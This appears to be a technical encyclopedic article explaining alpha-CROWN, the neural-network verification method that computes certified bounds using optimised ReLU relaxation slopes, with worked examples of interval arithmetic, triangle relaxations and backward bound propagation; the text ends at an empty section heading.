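# Alpha-CROWN: certified bounds on neural network outputs from optimised ReLU relaxation slopes

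## What a certified bound on a network's output is

Alpha-CROWN is an algorithm that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a neural network's output over a whole set of inputs. It is used in neural network verification, which aims to prove statements about a trained network that hold for every input in a set. The set is usually infinite, so testing inputs one at a time cannot cover it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced alpha-CROWN in *Fast and Complete*. It is now a core technique in alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the latest round of the field's annual contest, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

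The standard example is an image classifier. Changes too small for a person to notice can alter the label a network gives an image, and researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Ruling them out for a given image requires a statement that covers every slightly altered version of it.

### The network and the input set

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Write x for the input and set h⁽⁰⁾ = x. Layer k multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights W⁽ᵏ⁾ and adds a vector of biases b⁽ᵏ⁾:

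z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾

The entries of z⁽ᵏ⁾ are the pre-activations. In every hidden layer each of them then goes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0:

h⁽ᵏ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ᵏ⁾)

The last layer, number L, has no ReLU, so the outputs are y = z⁽ᴸ⁾. Convolutional networks fit the same formulas, with most of the weights equal to zero. A linear function over a simple set is easy to bound, and everything in the network except the ReLUs is linear up to a constant, so the outputs are hard to bound only because of the ReLUs.

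Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs and one hidden layer of three ReLUs, with pre-activations

z₁ = x₁ − x₂,  z₂ = x₂,  z₃ = −x₂

and output h₁ + h₂ − h₃. The last two terms put x₂ back together from its positive and negative parts, and h₁ adds whatever x₁ has in excess of x₂. The output is therefore max(x₁, x₂).

The input set C is usually a box around a given input x₀, containing every x whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. For an image, this means each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. This box is also called the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. Other norms give other shapes. For example, the ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the sizes of the changes. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), the original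 CROWN paper, covers ℓp balls for every p ≥ 1. A box can also be defined without reference to a particular example, for instance as a range of sensor readings.

### From a label to a margin

A classifier produces one score per class and picks the class with the highest. The question "can any change of at most ε per pixel flip this label?" is then a question about differences of scores. If i is the correct class and j a rival, the margin is

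f(x) = yᵢ(x) − yⱼ(x)

and the rival never wins as long as f(x) > 0 for every x in C. With ten classes there are nine margins to check. (Some authors ask for f(x) ≥ 0 instead, which matters only when two scores tie exactly.)

The margin is itself the output of a ReLU network. Both scores are linear in the last hidden layer, so subtracting row j of W⁽ᴸ⁾ from row i, and bⱼ from bᵢ, gives a new last layer with a single output, f. Verification methods therefore only need to check whether f stays positive on C.

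Merging the margin into the last layer also gives tighter bounds than bounding each output separately and then subtracting, as Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Suppose y₁ = h + 1 and y₂ = h, where h is between 0 and 3. The separate bounds are y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 3, which only guarantee that the margin y₁ − y₂ is at least −2. Merging the subtraction into the layer first cancels h and shows that the margin is exactly 1.

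Properties that don't involve small perturbations can be written in the same form. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for steering unmanned aircraft away from collisions. One property is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays at or below 1500 when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Here f is 1500 minus that score, and C is a box of distances, angles and speeds.

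For the small network above, imagine a classifier with a constant score y₁ = 2 for the correct class and y₂ = max(x₁, x₂) for the rival, and let both inputs range over [−1, 1]. The merged margin is

f(x) = 2 − h₁ − h₂ + h₃

### The minimum, the attack and the bound

The true minimum of f over C determines whether the label can change. In the example the minimum is 1, reached wherever one of the inputs equals 1, so the label is safe. For a network of realistic size, nobody can find the minimum by inspection, so people use two kinds of estimate, one that can be too high and one that can be too low.

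An attack searches C for an input with a low margin, typically by following the gradient of f downhill from several starting points. The margin it finds is the value of f at some point in C, so it is at or above the true minimum. In the example, an attack that checked only the centre of the box would report 2. An attack that finds a margin below zero has found a counterexample, but if it finds none, one may still exist. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a seemingly robust network still labelled correctly after an attack of 200 gradient steps with 10 random restarts. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same size limit, 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that made the network label the image "two".

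A certified lower bound comes from the other side. It is a number computed from the weights, together with a mathematical guarantee that f(x) is no smaller anywhere in C. The three line up as follows:

certified lower bound ≤ true minimum ≤ value found by an attack

A positive lower bound proves the property, and a negative upper bound refutes it. If zero lies between the two bounds, they don't determine whether the property holds.

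A negative certified bound is therefore not enough to determine whether any input in the box changes the label. In the example, interval arithmetic, the simplest certified method, gives −1, although the true minimum is 1 and no input in the box changes the label. A different network with a true minimum of −0.5, where some input does change the label, could get the same −1. In both cases the bound guarantees only that the rival never leads by more than 1. Alpha-CROWN is designed to reduce this ambiguity by tightening the bound.

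Some papers report the same ordering in terms of distance. A certified radius is no larger than the smallest input change that flips the label, and any successful attack must be at least as large as that change. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports certified radii on small networks within a factor of two or three of the exact ones, computed more than 10,000 times faster than with Reluplex, the exact solver of Katz and colleagues.

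### Sound, complete and incomplete

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input set and a property, and returns a verdict. Alpha-beta-CROWN returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown" (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*).

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. A lower bound is sound if f never goes below it on C. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and so is a lower bound of minus infinity. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question with a correct yes or no. A sound verifier that sometimes has to answer "unknown" is incomplete. Alpha-CROWN used alone is incomplete because it can't settle the question when its bound is negative. Complete verifiers address this with branch and bound, which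 splits a hard question into easier cases.

The meaning of "soundness" varies slightly between papers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), applies it only to the answer "holds" and counts a false "violated" as a failure of completeness. Katz and colleagues call their procedure sound only if both answers are trustworthy. The difference rarely causes trouble, because a claim of violation is easy to check by running the network on the alleged counterexample.

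The contest that Ladner and colleagues describe bases its scoring on this asymmetry. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one claiming a violation must produce an input that violates the property. In 2026 they tightened the check, and a counterexample must now meet the original conditions exactly to count against another tool's proof. One that misses an output condition by no more than 0.0001 still earns its points.

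### Why exact answers are expensive

Katz and colleagues argued that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input in C leads to an output that meets given linear conditions, such as a margin at or below zero. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a "yes" answer quickly given the right hint, but nobody knows a method that finds the answer in polynomial time on every instance. Such a method would make every other problem in NP solvable in polynomial time too.

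In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired the proof. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input itself as the hint, without showing that its coordinates need only a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once this pattern is fixed, every ReLU is either the identity or zero, so the remaining problem is to satisfy a set of linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

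To show that the problem is hard, both papers translate logical formulas into networks. The formulas consist of clauses with three terms each, and deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses is a classic NP-complete problem. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. One ReLU thus evaluates a clause, and the sum over all clauses reaches the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. The catch is that a network's inputs are real numbers, not bits. The original device for forcing them close to 0 or 1 let other values through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

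max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else.

The on/off patterns also explain why the problem can take so much computation. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ of them, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of one collision-avoidance network. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, one output and a box of inputs, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it stays NP-complete even for networks only four neurons wide. It becomes tractable when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

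Even an approximate answer is hard to compute in the worst case. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of roughly ln n of the true one for ℓ1 perturbations, where n is the number of neurons. Fast methods such as alpha-CROWN therefore cannot guarantee a close answer on every network. But trained networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues, for example, found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs.

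### Interval arithmetic

The simplest sound method replaces every number in the computation by an interval that certainly contains it. Intervals add end to end, and subtraction pairs opposite ends:

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

The intervals for a whole layer can be described by their midpoints μ and half-widths r. The layer turns μ into Wμ + b and r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of the weight matrix W. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of each interval gives the ends of the new interval. According to Gowal and colleagues, the whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

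In the small example, x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1], so z₁ is in [−2, 2], and z₂ and z₃ are in [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, h₁ is in [0, 2], and h₂ and h₃ are in [0, 1]. The lowest value of 2 − h₁ − h₂ + h₃ that these intervals allow is 2 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1, which is the useless bound from before.

No input produces that value, because h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = −1 and h₂ = 1 requires x₂ = 1. Interval arithmetic allows both at once because it keeps only the range of each value, not how the value depends on the input. This is called the dependency problem. For example, if x is in [−1, 1], x − x is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [−1 − 1, 1 − (−1)] = [−2, 2], as it would for two unrelated numbers in that range.

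Such repetitions are common in a ReLU network, since each input typically feeds many neurons whose outputs the next layer combines. In the example, the pairs (z₁, z₂) that can occur fill a slanted parallelogram of area 4, but interval arithmetic encloses it in an upright rectangle of area 8. It then computes the next layer's bounds over the whole rectangle, even though half of it is unreachable. In a deep network, this kind of enlargement happens again at every layer.

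How loose the interval bound is depends on the network. Gowal and colleagues included the bound in the training objective and obtained networks on which it is tight. On networks trained without this objective, the bound is often too loose to prove anything.

Carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers can give tighter bounds. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) includes a small network with inputs x and y on which plain intervals give an upper bound of 22. Reaching 22 would require one hidden neuron to be at 27 while the other is at 5, which no input produces. Keeping the output as the expression x + 2y until the end gives the exact range, 6 to 16. The range is exact because this network's output is a single linear expression over the whole input set. A ReLU that is on for some inputs and off for others has no such expression, so CROWN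 and alpha-CROWN bound it with straight lines above and below.

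## Pre-activation bounds and the linear relaxation of one ReLU

To bound a ReLU's output h = max(0, z) with linear functions, a verifier first needs bounds on its input z. These pre-activation bounds are two numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every network input x in C. They determine which linear functions of z can bound h.

### The three states of a ReLU

The signs of l and u put every ReLU in one of three states:

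- If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is always off, and h = 0.
- If l ≥ 0, it is always on, and h = z.
- If l < 0 < u, it is unstable, meaning that it may be off for some inputs in C and on for others.

A ReLU is stable if it is off for every input in C or on for every input in C. Replacing it by 0 or by z, respectively, is exact, so all the error comes from the unstable ReLUs.

The small network from before, with margin f(x) = 2 − h₁ − h₂ + h₃, shows how much this matters. Suppose x₁ lies in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 0]. Then z₁ = x₁ − x₂ is in [0.5, 2], z₂ = x₂ is in [−1, 0] and z₃ = −x₂ is in [0, 1]. The first and third ReLUs are always on and the second is always off, so

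f(x) = 2 − (x₁ − x₂) − 0 + (−x₂) = 2 − x₁

The network is linear on this box, so its exact minimum of 1 can be computed directly. On the original box, where both inputs range over [−1, 1], all three intervals cross zero, so all three ReLUs are unstable.

A ReLU's state depends on the computed bounds as well as on the network. If its input z actually ranges over [0.1, 3] but the verifier can only establish [−0.2, 3], the verifier has to treat the ReLU as unstable, even though the ReLU is always active.

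### The triangle relaxation

Over the interval from l to u, the graph of an unstable ReLU consists of two straight pieces. One runs along the axis from (l, 0) to (0, 0), and the other rises from there to (u, u). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, enclosed this graph with three linear inequalities:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together they describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Ehlers built a linear program from these triangles and used it to discard large groups of on/off patterns without checking each one.

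The upper edge of the triangle is the chord, which joins the two ends of the graph. It rises by u over a distance of u − l, so its slope is u/(u − l). It is 0 at z = l, so its intercept is −ul/(u − l), which is positive because l is negative. On [−2, 2], for example, the slope is 2/4 and the intercept is 4/4, so the chord is z/2 + 1.

The triangle is the convex hull of the graph, that is, the smallest convex region that contains it. (A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.) The proof has two halves:

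1. Every point of the graph satisfies the three inequalities. The first two hold because max(0, z) is at least 0 and at least z. The chord meets the graph at l and u and passes above it at 0, and both the chord and the graph are straight between these points, so the third inequality holds too. A region defined by linear inequalities is convex, so the hull lies inside the triangle.
2. The three corners of the triangle lie on the graph, so the hull contains them. Since the hull is convex, it also contains everything between them, which is the whole triangle.

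Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved a version for activation functions in general in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The hull is the region between the greatest convex function nowhere above the activation function and the smallest concave function nowhere below it. ReLU is convex, so it is its own lower boundary, and the chord is the upper one. No convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter than this, but one that treats several ReLUs together can be.

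### Why the upper line is fixed

An upper line is valid if it is at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u. The chord has exactly these values. Subtracting the chord from any other valid upper line therefore gives a linear function that is non-negative at both ends of the interval, and so throughout it. This means no valid upper line goes below the chord on the interval.

Other upper lines are also valid. Zhang and colleagues allow any line through (l, 0) with a slope of at least u/(u − l), the slope of the chord. On [−2, 2], a slope of 0.75 gives the line 0.75z + 1.5, which allows h to be 3 at z = 2, where the ReLU's output is 2. A steeper line meets the chord at l and lies above it for every larger z, so it has no advantage in relaxing this ReLU. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, accordingly describe the upper line as "uniquely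 determined".

This argument assumes that the verifier has only an interval for z. This is true of alpha-CROWN, which always uses the chord as the upper bound. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, use a more precise region that describes all the pre-activations of a layer jointly. This region can exclude combinations of values that the separate intervals allow, so a line with a different slope from the chord can give a tighter bound. They therefore optimise the upper slopes too.

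### The lower line and alpha

From below, the triangle has two edges, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Alpha-CROWN replaces them with a single line through the origin:

h ≥ αz

The line αz is a valid lower bound exactly when 0 ≤ α ≤ 1. At z = l, the ReLU outputs 0, so we need αl ≤ 0, and since l is negative, α must be at least 0. At z = u, the ReLU outputs u, so we need αu ≤ u, and since u is positive, α must be at most 1. Conversely, any α between 0 and 1 works for every z, because αz ≤ z when z ≥ 0 and αz ≤ 0 when z is negative.

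On [−2, 2], a slope of 1.2 fails at the right end, where the line reaches 2.4 but the ReLU's output is only 2. A slope of −0.1 fails at the left end, where the line is at 0.2 and the output is 0. Either line could produce a claimed lower bound above the true minimum, which would make the verifier unsound.

Only lower lines through the origin need to be considered. A valid lower line cannot pass above the origin, since the ReLU's output there is 0. If it passes below, some line αz with α between 0 and 1 is at least as high over the whole interval. For instance, 1.2z − 0.4 is valid on [−2, 2], but it never rises above the line z there.

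For any α between 0 and 1, αz ≤ max(0, z) holds for every real number z. An algorithm can therefore adjust α within this range for any unstable ReLU, whatever l and u are, without losing soundness. The chord is an upper bound only for z between l and u, so l and u must be guaranteed bounds on z. For example, the chord on [−2, 2] is z/2 + 1, which gives 2.5 at z = 3, below the true output of 3.

### Why one lower line, and what it costs

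Salman and colleagues point out that no single linear function can reproduce both lower edges of the triangle. Alpha-CROWN still uses one lower line because it works by substitution. It starts from the output as a linear expression in the last hidden layer, replaces each h with a linear expression in z, writes each z in terms of the previous layer, and continues until only x remains. Substituting max(0, z) for h would put the ReLU back into the expression. One lower line keeps the number of expressions at one, whereas keeping both edges as alternatives would double it at each unstable ReLU whose lower edges the bound needs, so 20 of these would produce more than a million. Li and colleagues compare the running time of the whole backward pass to that of an ordinary gradient computation.

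A linear program can use all three sides of every triangle at once, but it needs a solver, and solvers are hard to run in parallel on GPUs. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes CROWN as a few orders of magnitude faster than linear programming.

The line αz is a weighted average of the two edges, h ≥ z and h ≥ 0, since αz = α · z + (1 − α) · 0. A larger α puts more weight on h ≥ z, which is exact when the ReLU is on, and less on h ≥ 0, which is exact when it is off. The line is (1 − α)u below the ReLU at z = u and α|l| below it at z = l, so increasing α reduces the error at u and increases it at l.

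Which end matters depends on the rest of the network. Suppose z is in [−2, 2] and the quantity to bound is h − z/2, where the second term comes from other neurons that share the same inputs. This quantity equals |z|/2, so its true minimum is 0. Replacing h by αz leaves (α − ½)z, with these results:

- α = 0 gives a lower bound of −1.
- α = 1 also gives −1.
- α = ½ gives 0, which is exact.

The full triangle also gives 0, because averaging h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z yields h ≥ z/2. Here the right α removes the loss. If the quantity is h + z/2, however, the true minimum is −1, which α = 0 gives exactly, while α = ½ gives −2. The ReLU and its interval are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on l and u can pick the best α for both. CROWN uses a fixed rule of this kind, while alpha-CROWN optimises the slopes.

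Chiu and colleagues state a related result for a whole layer. If each pre-activation can take any value in its own interval, independently of the others, then for every weighted sum of the ReLU outputs some choice of slopes gives the exact minimum. Here α = 0 always achieves this. If an unstable ReLU has a positive weight, its minimum contribution is 0, which the bound h ≥ 0 gives exactly. If the weight is negative, the minimum is at z = u, where the chord is exact. Other values of α become useful when the substitution continues back to x, because the pre-activations then depend on shared inputs, as in the example with h − z/2.

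### How the error depends on l and u

The chord is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is |l|u/(u − l). The triangle has base |l| along the axis and height u, so its area is |l|u/2. With a single lower line, the permitted region is larger than the triangle, and its size can depend on α. The table gives these figures for three intervals.

| Interval | Chord | Largest gap above the ReLU | Triangle area | Area between the chord and αz |
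|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | z/2 + 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 for every α |
| [−1, 3] | 3z/4 + 3/4 | 0.75 | 1.5 | from 6 at α = 0 down to 2 at α = 1 |
| [−1, 1] | z/2 + 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 for every α |

The intervals [−2, 2] and [−1, 3] are equally wide, but the triangle on [−1, 3] is smaller because the interval is less centred on zero. Shifting the interval to [0, 4] would make the ReLU stable and remove the error. The gap is always smaller than both |l| and u, so a ReLU whose interval barely crosses zero adds little error. On [−5, 0.1], for example, the gap is about 0.1.

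Now suppose a better computation shows that z never exceeds 1, so [−1, 3] shrinks to [−1, 1]. The triangle's area falls from 1.5 to 0.5. At z = 1, the old chord allowed h to be as high as 1.5, while the new one limits it to 1, its true value. With α = 0, the lower line's worst error also falls, from 3 at z = 3 to 1 at z = 1. The chord depends only on l and u, so no choice of α could have improved it.

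Tighter pre-activation bounds help in a second way, as LeCates and Wu note, because they leave fewer ReLUs unstable in the first place.

### How a verifier obtains l and u

Each hidden pre-activation is the output of a smaller network made up of the layers before it, so a verifier can compute its lower bound l and upper bound u in the same way it bounds the final output. Li and colleagues call this the simplest and tightest way to get these bounds for backward propagation.

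The verifier works through the layers in order:

1. In layer 1, each z is a linear function of x, so interval arithmetic over the input box already gives exact bounds. The interval [−2, 2] for x₁ − x₂ in the small network is one of these.
2. The bounds for layer 1 determine the state of each of its ReLUs, and the chord of each unstable one. With these lines in place, the verifier bounds every pre-activation in layer 2 by substituting back to the input.
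3. It repeats this for each later layer, using the bounds from all the layers before, and bounds the output last.

Errors in the bounds can build up across layers, because a loose bound on one neuron can make a ReLU in the next layer unstable. For example, suppose that a ReLU h has an input z with computed bounds [−1, 3], and that a neuron in the next layer has the pre-activation z′ = h − 1.2. The chord allows h to reach 3, and the lower line with α = 0 keeps it at or above 0, so z′ is in [−1.2, 1.8] and the next ReLU is unstable. If z is in fact at most 1, a verifier using that tighter bound would find z′ in [−1.2, −0.2], and the next ReLU would be always off. Salman and colleagues list this build-up among the causes of loose results and warn that it can be a particular problem in very deep networks.

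The slopes also affect these intermediate bounds. With α = 1 in the same example, the lower bound on z′ would be −1 − 1.2 = −2.2 instead of −1.2. Xu and colleagues therefore optimise the slopes for the hidden layers' bounds together with those for the output.

Every hidden neuron needs its own l and u, and large networks can have millions of neurons, so verifiers differ in how much work they put into each one. Ehlers started with interval arithmetic, then solved two linear programs per neuron to minimise and maximise its value. He also added the conditions a counterexample would have to meet, so the bounds only had to hold for inputs that could still be counterexamples. The new bounds gave smaller triangles, which he could use to repeat the process. Salman and colleagues also solved linear programs for individual neurons, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000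 nodes.

Luna, a C++ implementation of alpha-CROWN by LeCates and Wu, reduces computation by first running interval arithmetic through the whole network. It then uses backward passes to tighten the bounds of only the ReLUs that still look unstable. The others don't need tighter bounds, because replacing them with 0 or z is already exact. Luna also offers a faster variant, CROWN-IBP, which skips the backward passes for hidden layers and uses the interval bounds throughout, but gives looser results.

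## Carrying linear bounds back to the input with fixed slopes

CROWN does the backward substitution described above once, with fixed slopes, and alpha-CROWN repeats it many times with different slopes. At each unstable ReLU, the pass uses either the lower line or the chord.

### Choosing between the two lines

Suppose the expression to bound from below contains a term a·h, where h is the output of an unstable ReLU and a is its coefficient. If a is positive, the term is smallest when h is smallest, so the lower line gives a valid bound:

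a·h ≥ a·αz

If a is negative, the term is smallest when h is largest, so the bound has to use the chord:

a·h ≥ a·u(z − l)/(u − l)

An upper bound reverses both choices, using the chord for positive coefficients and the lower line for negative ones. A stable ReLU needs no choice because it is exactly z or exactly 0 over its whole input range.

A new example network shows how the slopes enter the bound. Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and

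z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂,  z₃ = x₁ + 1

y = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5h₃ + 0.6

The task is to prove that y is always positive. Interval arithmetic gives the exact pre-activation ranges, which are [−2, 2] for z₁ and z₂ and [0, 2] for z₃. The third ReLU is therefore always on, which leaves two unstable ReLUs with slopes α₁ and α₂.

The true minimum of y is 0.1. Replacing h₃ by x₁ + 1 gives y = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5x₁ + 0.1. If x₁ is negative or zero, then h₁, h₂ and −0.5x₁ are all nonnegative, so y is at least 0.1. If x₁ is positive, h₁ + h₂ is at least z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, so y is at least 1.5x₁ + 0.1. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, y equals 0.1.

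For the lower bound, h₁ and h₂ have positive coefficients, so their lower lines replace them:

y ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5(x₁ + 1) + 0.6
 = (α₁ + α₂ − 0.5)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂ + 0.1

Each input can move to whichever end of [−1, 1] makes its term most negative. The lower bound on y is therefore

0.1 − |α₁ + α₂ − 0.5| − |α₁ − α₂|

For the upper bound, the same positive coefficients select the chords, z₁/2 + 1 and z₂/2 + 1:

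y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 − 0.5(x₁ + 1) + 0.6 = 0.5x₁ + 2.1

This is at most 2.6, compared with 4.6 from interval arithmetic and a true maximum of 1.6. The bound contains no alpha, so no choice of slopes can improve it. In other networks the upper bound can depend on the slopes too, because, as LeCates and Wu explain, the bound uses a lower line wherever an unstable ReLU has a negative coefficient.

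### The matrix recursion

A deeper network repeats these steps for each layer. Let A⁽ᵏ⁾ be the row of coefficients that multiply h⁽ᵏ⁾, and let c be the sum of the constants so far. For a network with a single output f, the pass starts with A⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᴸ⁾ and c = b⁽ᴸ⁾. Then, for each hidden layer k from L − 1 down to 1:

1. Choose a line for each neuron from the sign of its entry in A⁽ᵏ⁾. Put the slopes on the diagonal of a matrix D⁽ᵏ⁾ and the intercepts in a vector t⁽ᵏ⁾.
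2. Add A⁽ᵏ⁾t⁽ᵏ⁾ + A⁽ᵏ⁾D⁽ᵏ⁾b⁽ᵏ⁾ to c.
3. Compute the coefficients for the layer before: A⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾D⁽ᵏ⁾W⁽ᵏ⁾.

For a lower bound, the slopes and intercepts are as follows:

| ReLU | Coefficient in A⁽ᵏ⁾ | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | any | 1 | 0 |
| Always off | any | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable | zero or positive | α | 0 |
| Unstable | negative | u/(u − l) | −ul/(u − l) |

At the input, h⁽⁰⁾ is x itself, and the result is

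f(x) ≥ A⁽⁰⁾x + c, with A⁽⁰⁾ = W⁽ᴸ⁾D⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ D⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾

In the example, A⁽¹⁾ is (1, 1, −0.5) and D⁽¹⁾ has α₁, α₂ and 1 on its diagonal. Multiplying A⁽¹⁾D⁽¹⁾ by the first layer's weights gives A⁽⁰⁾ = (α₁ + α₂ − 0.5, α₁ − α₂), as before. The intercepts are all zero, and the bias of z₃ lowers c from 0.6 to 0.1.

If every ReLU were stable, the diagonals would contain only zeros and ones, A⁽⁰⁾ would be the gradient of f, and the bound would be exact. An unstable ReLU contributes a slope between 0 and 1 instead. If its coefficient is negative, it also contributes the chord's intercept, which lowers c.

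Zhang and colleagues give a full proof that the result is sound, which follows the same steps. Each replacement produces an expression that never exceeds the previous one, so the final expression never exceeds f. The proof also shows that errors never cancel, because the bound can only stay the same or fall as the pass moves toward the input.

### Why the coefficients must be complete before the choice

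In a deeper network, the relevant sign is that of the entry in A⁽ᵏ⁾, rather than of any one weight, because the entry can combine contributions from many later neurons.

An example from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, shows the difference. Their method, DeepPoly, carries out essentially the same backward substitution as CROWN. Their network has the same inputs, z₁ and z₂ as the example above, but it has a second hidden layer with pre-activations

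v₁ = h₁ + h₂,  v₂ = h₁ − h₂

One of its outputs is max(0, v₁) + max(0, v₂) + 1. With slope 0 for the lower lines, the backward pass gives v₁ in [0, 3] and v₂ in [−2, 2], so the ReLU on v₁ is always on and the one on v₂ is unstable. An upper bound on the output uses the chord v₂/2 + 1:

v₁ + v₂/2 + 2 = 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 2

The neuron h₂ contributes +1 through v₁ and −0.5 through v₂. Its total coefficient is 0.5, which is positive, so the chord replaces it, as it does h₁:

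1.5(z₁/2 + 1) + 0.5(z₂/2 + 1) + 2 = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4

The maximum over the box is 5.5, and the true maximum is 5.

Suppose a verifier first bounded v₁ and v₂ separately as linear functions of the inputs. It would use the chord for h₂ in the bound on v₁, and the lower line for h₂ in the bound on v₂, where h₂ has a negative coefficient. This gives v₁ ≤ x₁ + 2 and v₂ ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, and substituting these into v₁ + v₂/2 + 2 gives a maximum of 6. The calculation contradicts itself by using a high value of h₂ in one place and a low value in another. Adding up the coefficients of h₂ first avoids this. Interval arithmetic, which does not track the connection between h₁ and h₂, gives 7.

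The same issue arises in residual networks, where a layer's output can skip ahead and feed several later layers. The coefficients from all those layers have to be added before the pass can choose a line. In Luna, LeCates and Wu therefore count, for each node, the later nodes that still have to send coefficients back, and the pass handles a node only when its count reaches zero. They warn that a fixed reverse order could reach a node too early.

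### Concretisation

The linear bound A⁽⁰⁾x + c holds for every x in C. Concretisation turns it into a number by taking its minimum over C.

For an ℓp ball of radius ε around x₀, write x = x₀ + εv, where the ℓp norm of v is at most 1. Hölder's inequality limits how far the product A⁽⁰⁾v can be from zero: its size is at most the ℓq norm of A⁽⁰⁾, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The lower bound on f is therefore

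A⁽⁰⁾x₀ + c − ε‖A⁽⁰⁾‖_q

An upper bound adds ε‖A⁽⁰⁾‖_q instead, using the coefficients and constant from its own backward pass. This step needs no optimisation solver, and it is exact because some v in the ball always reaches the limit. All the looseness therefore comes from the lines used to relax the ReLUs.

For example, if A⁽⁰⁾ is (3, −4) and ε is 1, the amount to subtract depends on the shape of the input set:

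- For a box (p = ∞, q = 1), it is 3 + 4 = 7, because each input can move to its worst end independently.
- For an ℓ2 ball (p = q = 2), it is √(9 + 16) = 5.
- For an ℓ1 ball (p = 1, q = ∞), it is 4, because the worst change spends the whole budget on the input with the largest coefficient.

The example network's box has x₀ = (0, 0) and ε = 1, so the formula subtracts the sum of the absolute coefficients, which are the two absolute values in the bound on y.

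### What the backward pass costs

The pass bounds a single output by multiplying a row vector by each layer's weight matrix in turn. With m layers of n neurons each, this takes on the order of mn² multiplications, about as many as evaluating the network once.

The hidden layers take far more computation, because every neuron in them needs its own l and u. The rows for the n neurons of a layer form an n × n matrix, and multiplying it by a weight matrix takes on the order of n³ steps. Bounding layer k requires about k such multiplications to get back to the input. Since 1 + 2 + … + m grows like m², the total is O(m²n³), as Zhang and colleagues report for a network with n outputs. Doubling the depth multiplies the work by about four, and doubling the width multiplies it by about eight.

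A verifier can save time by stopping the substitution early. In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues suggest either carrying only some neurons all the way back or stopping at an intermediate layer and using the numerical bounds already known there. Salman and colleagues point out that stopping after a single layer every time gives interval arithmetic. In the DeepPoly example, this means using h₁ ≤ 2 and h₂ ≤ 2 directly, which raises the upper bound on v₁ from 3 to 4.

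### Fixed rules for the slope

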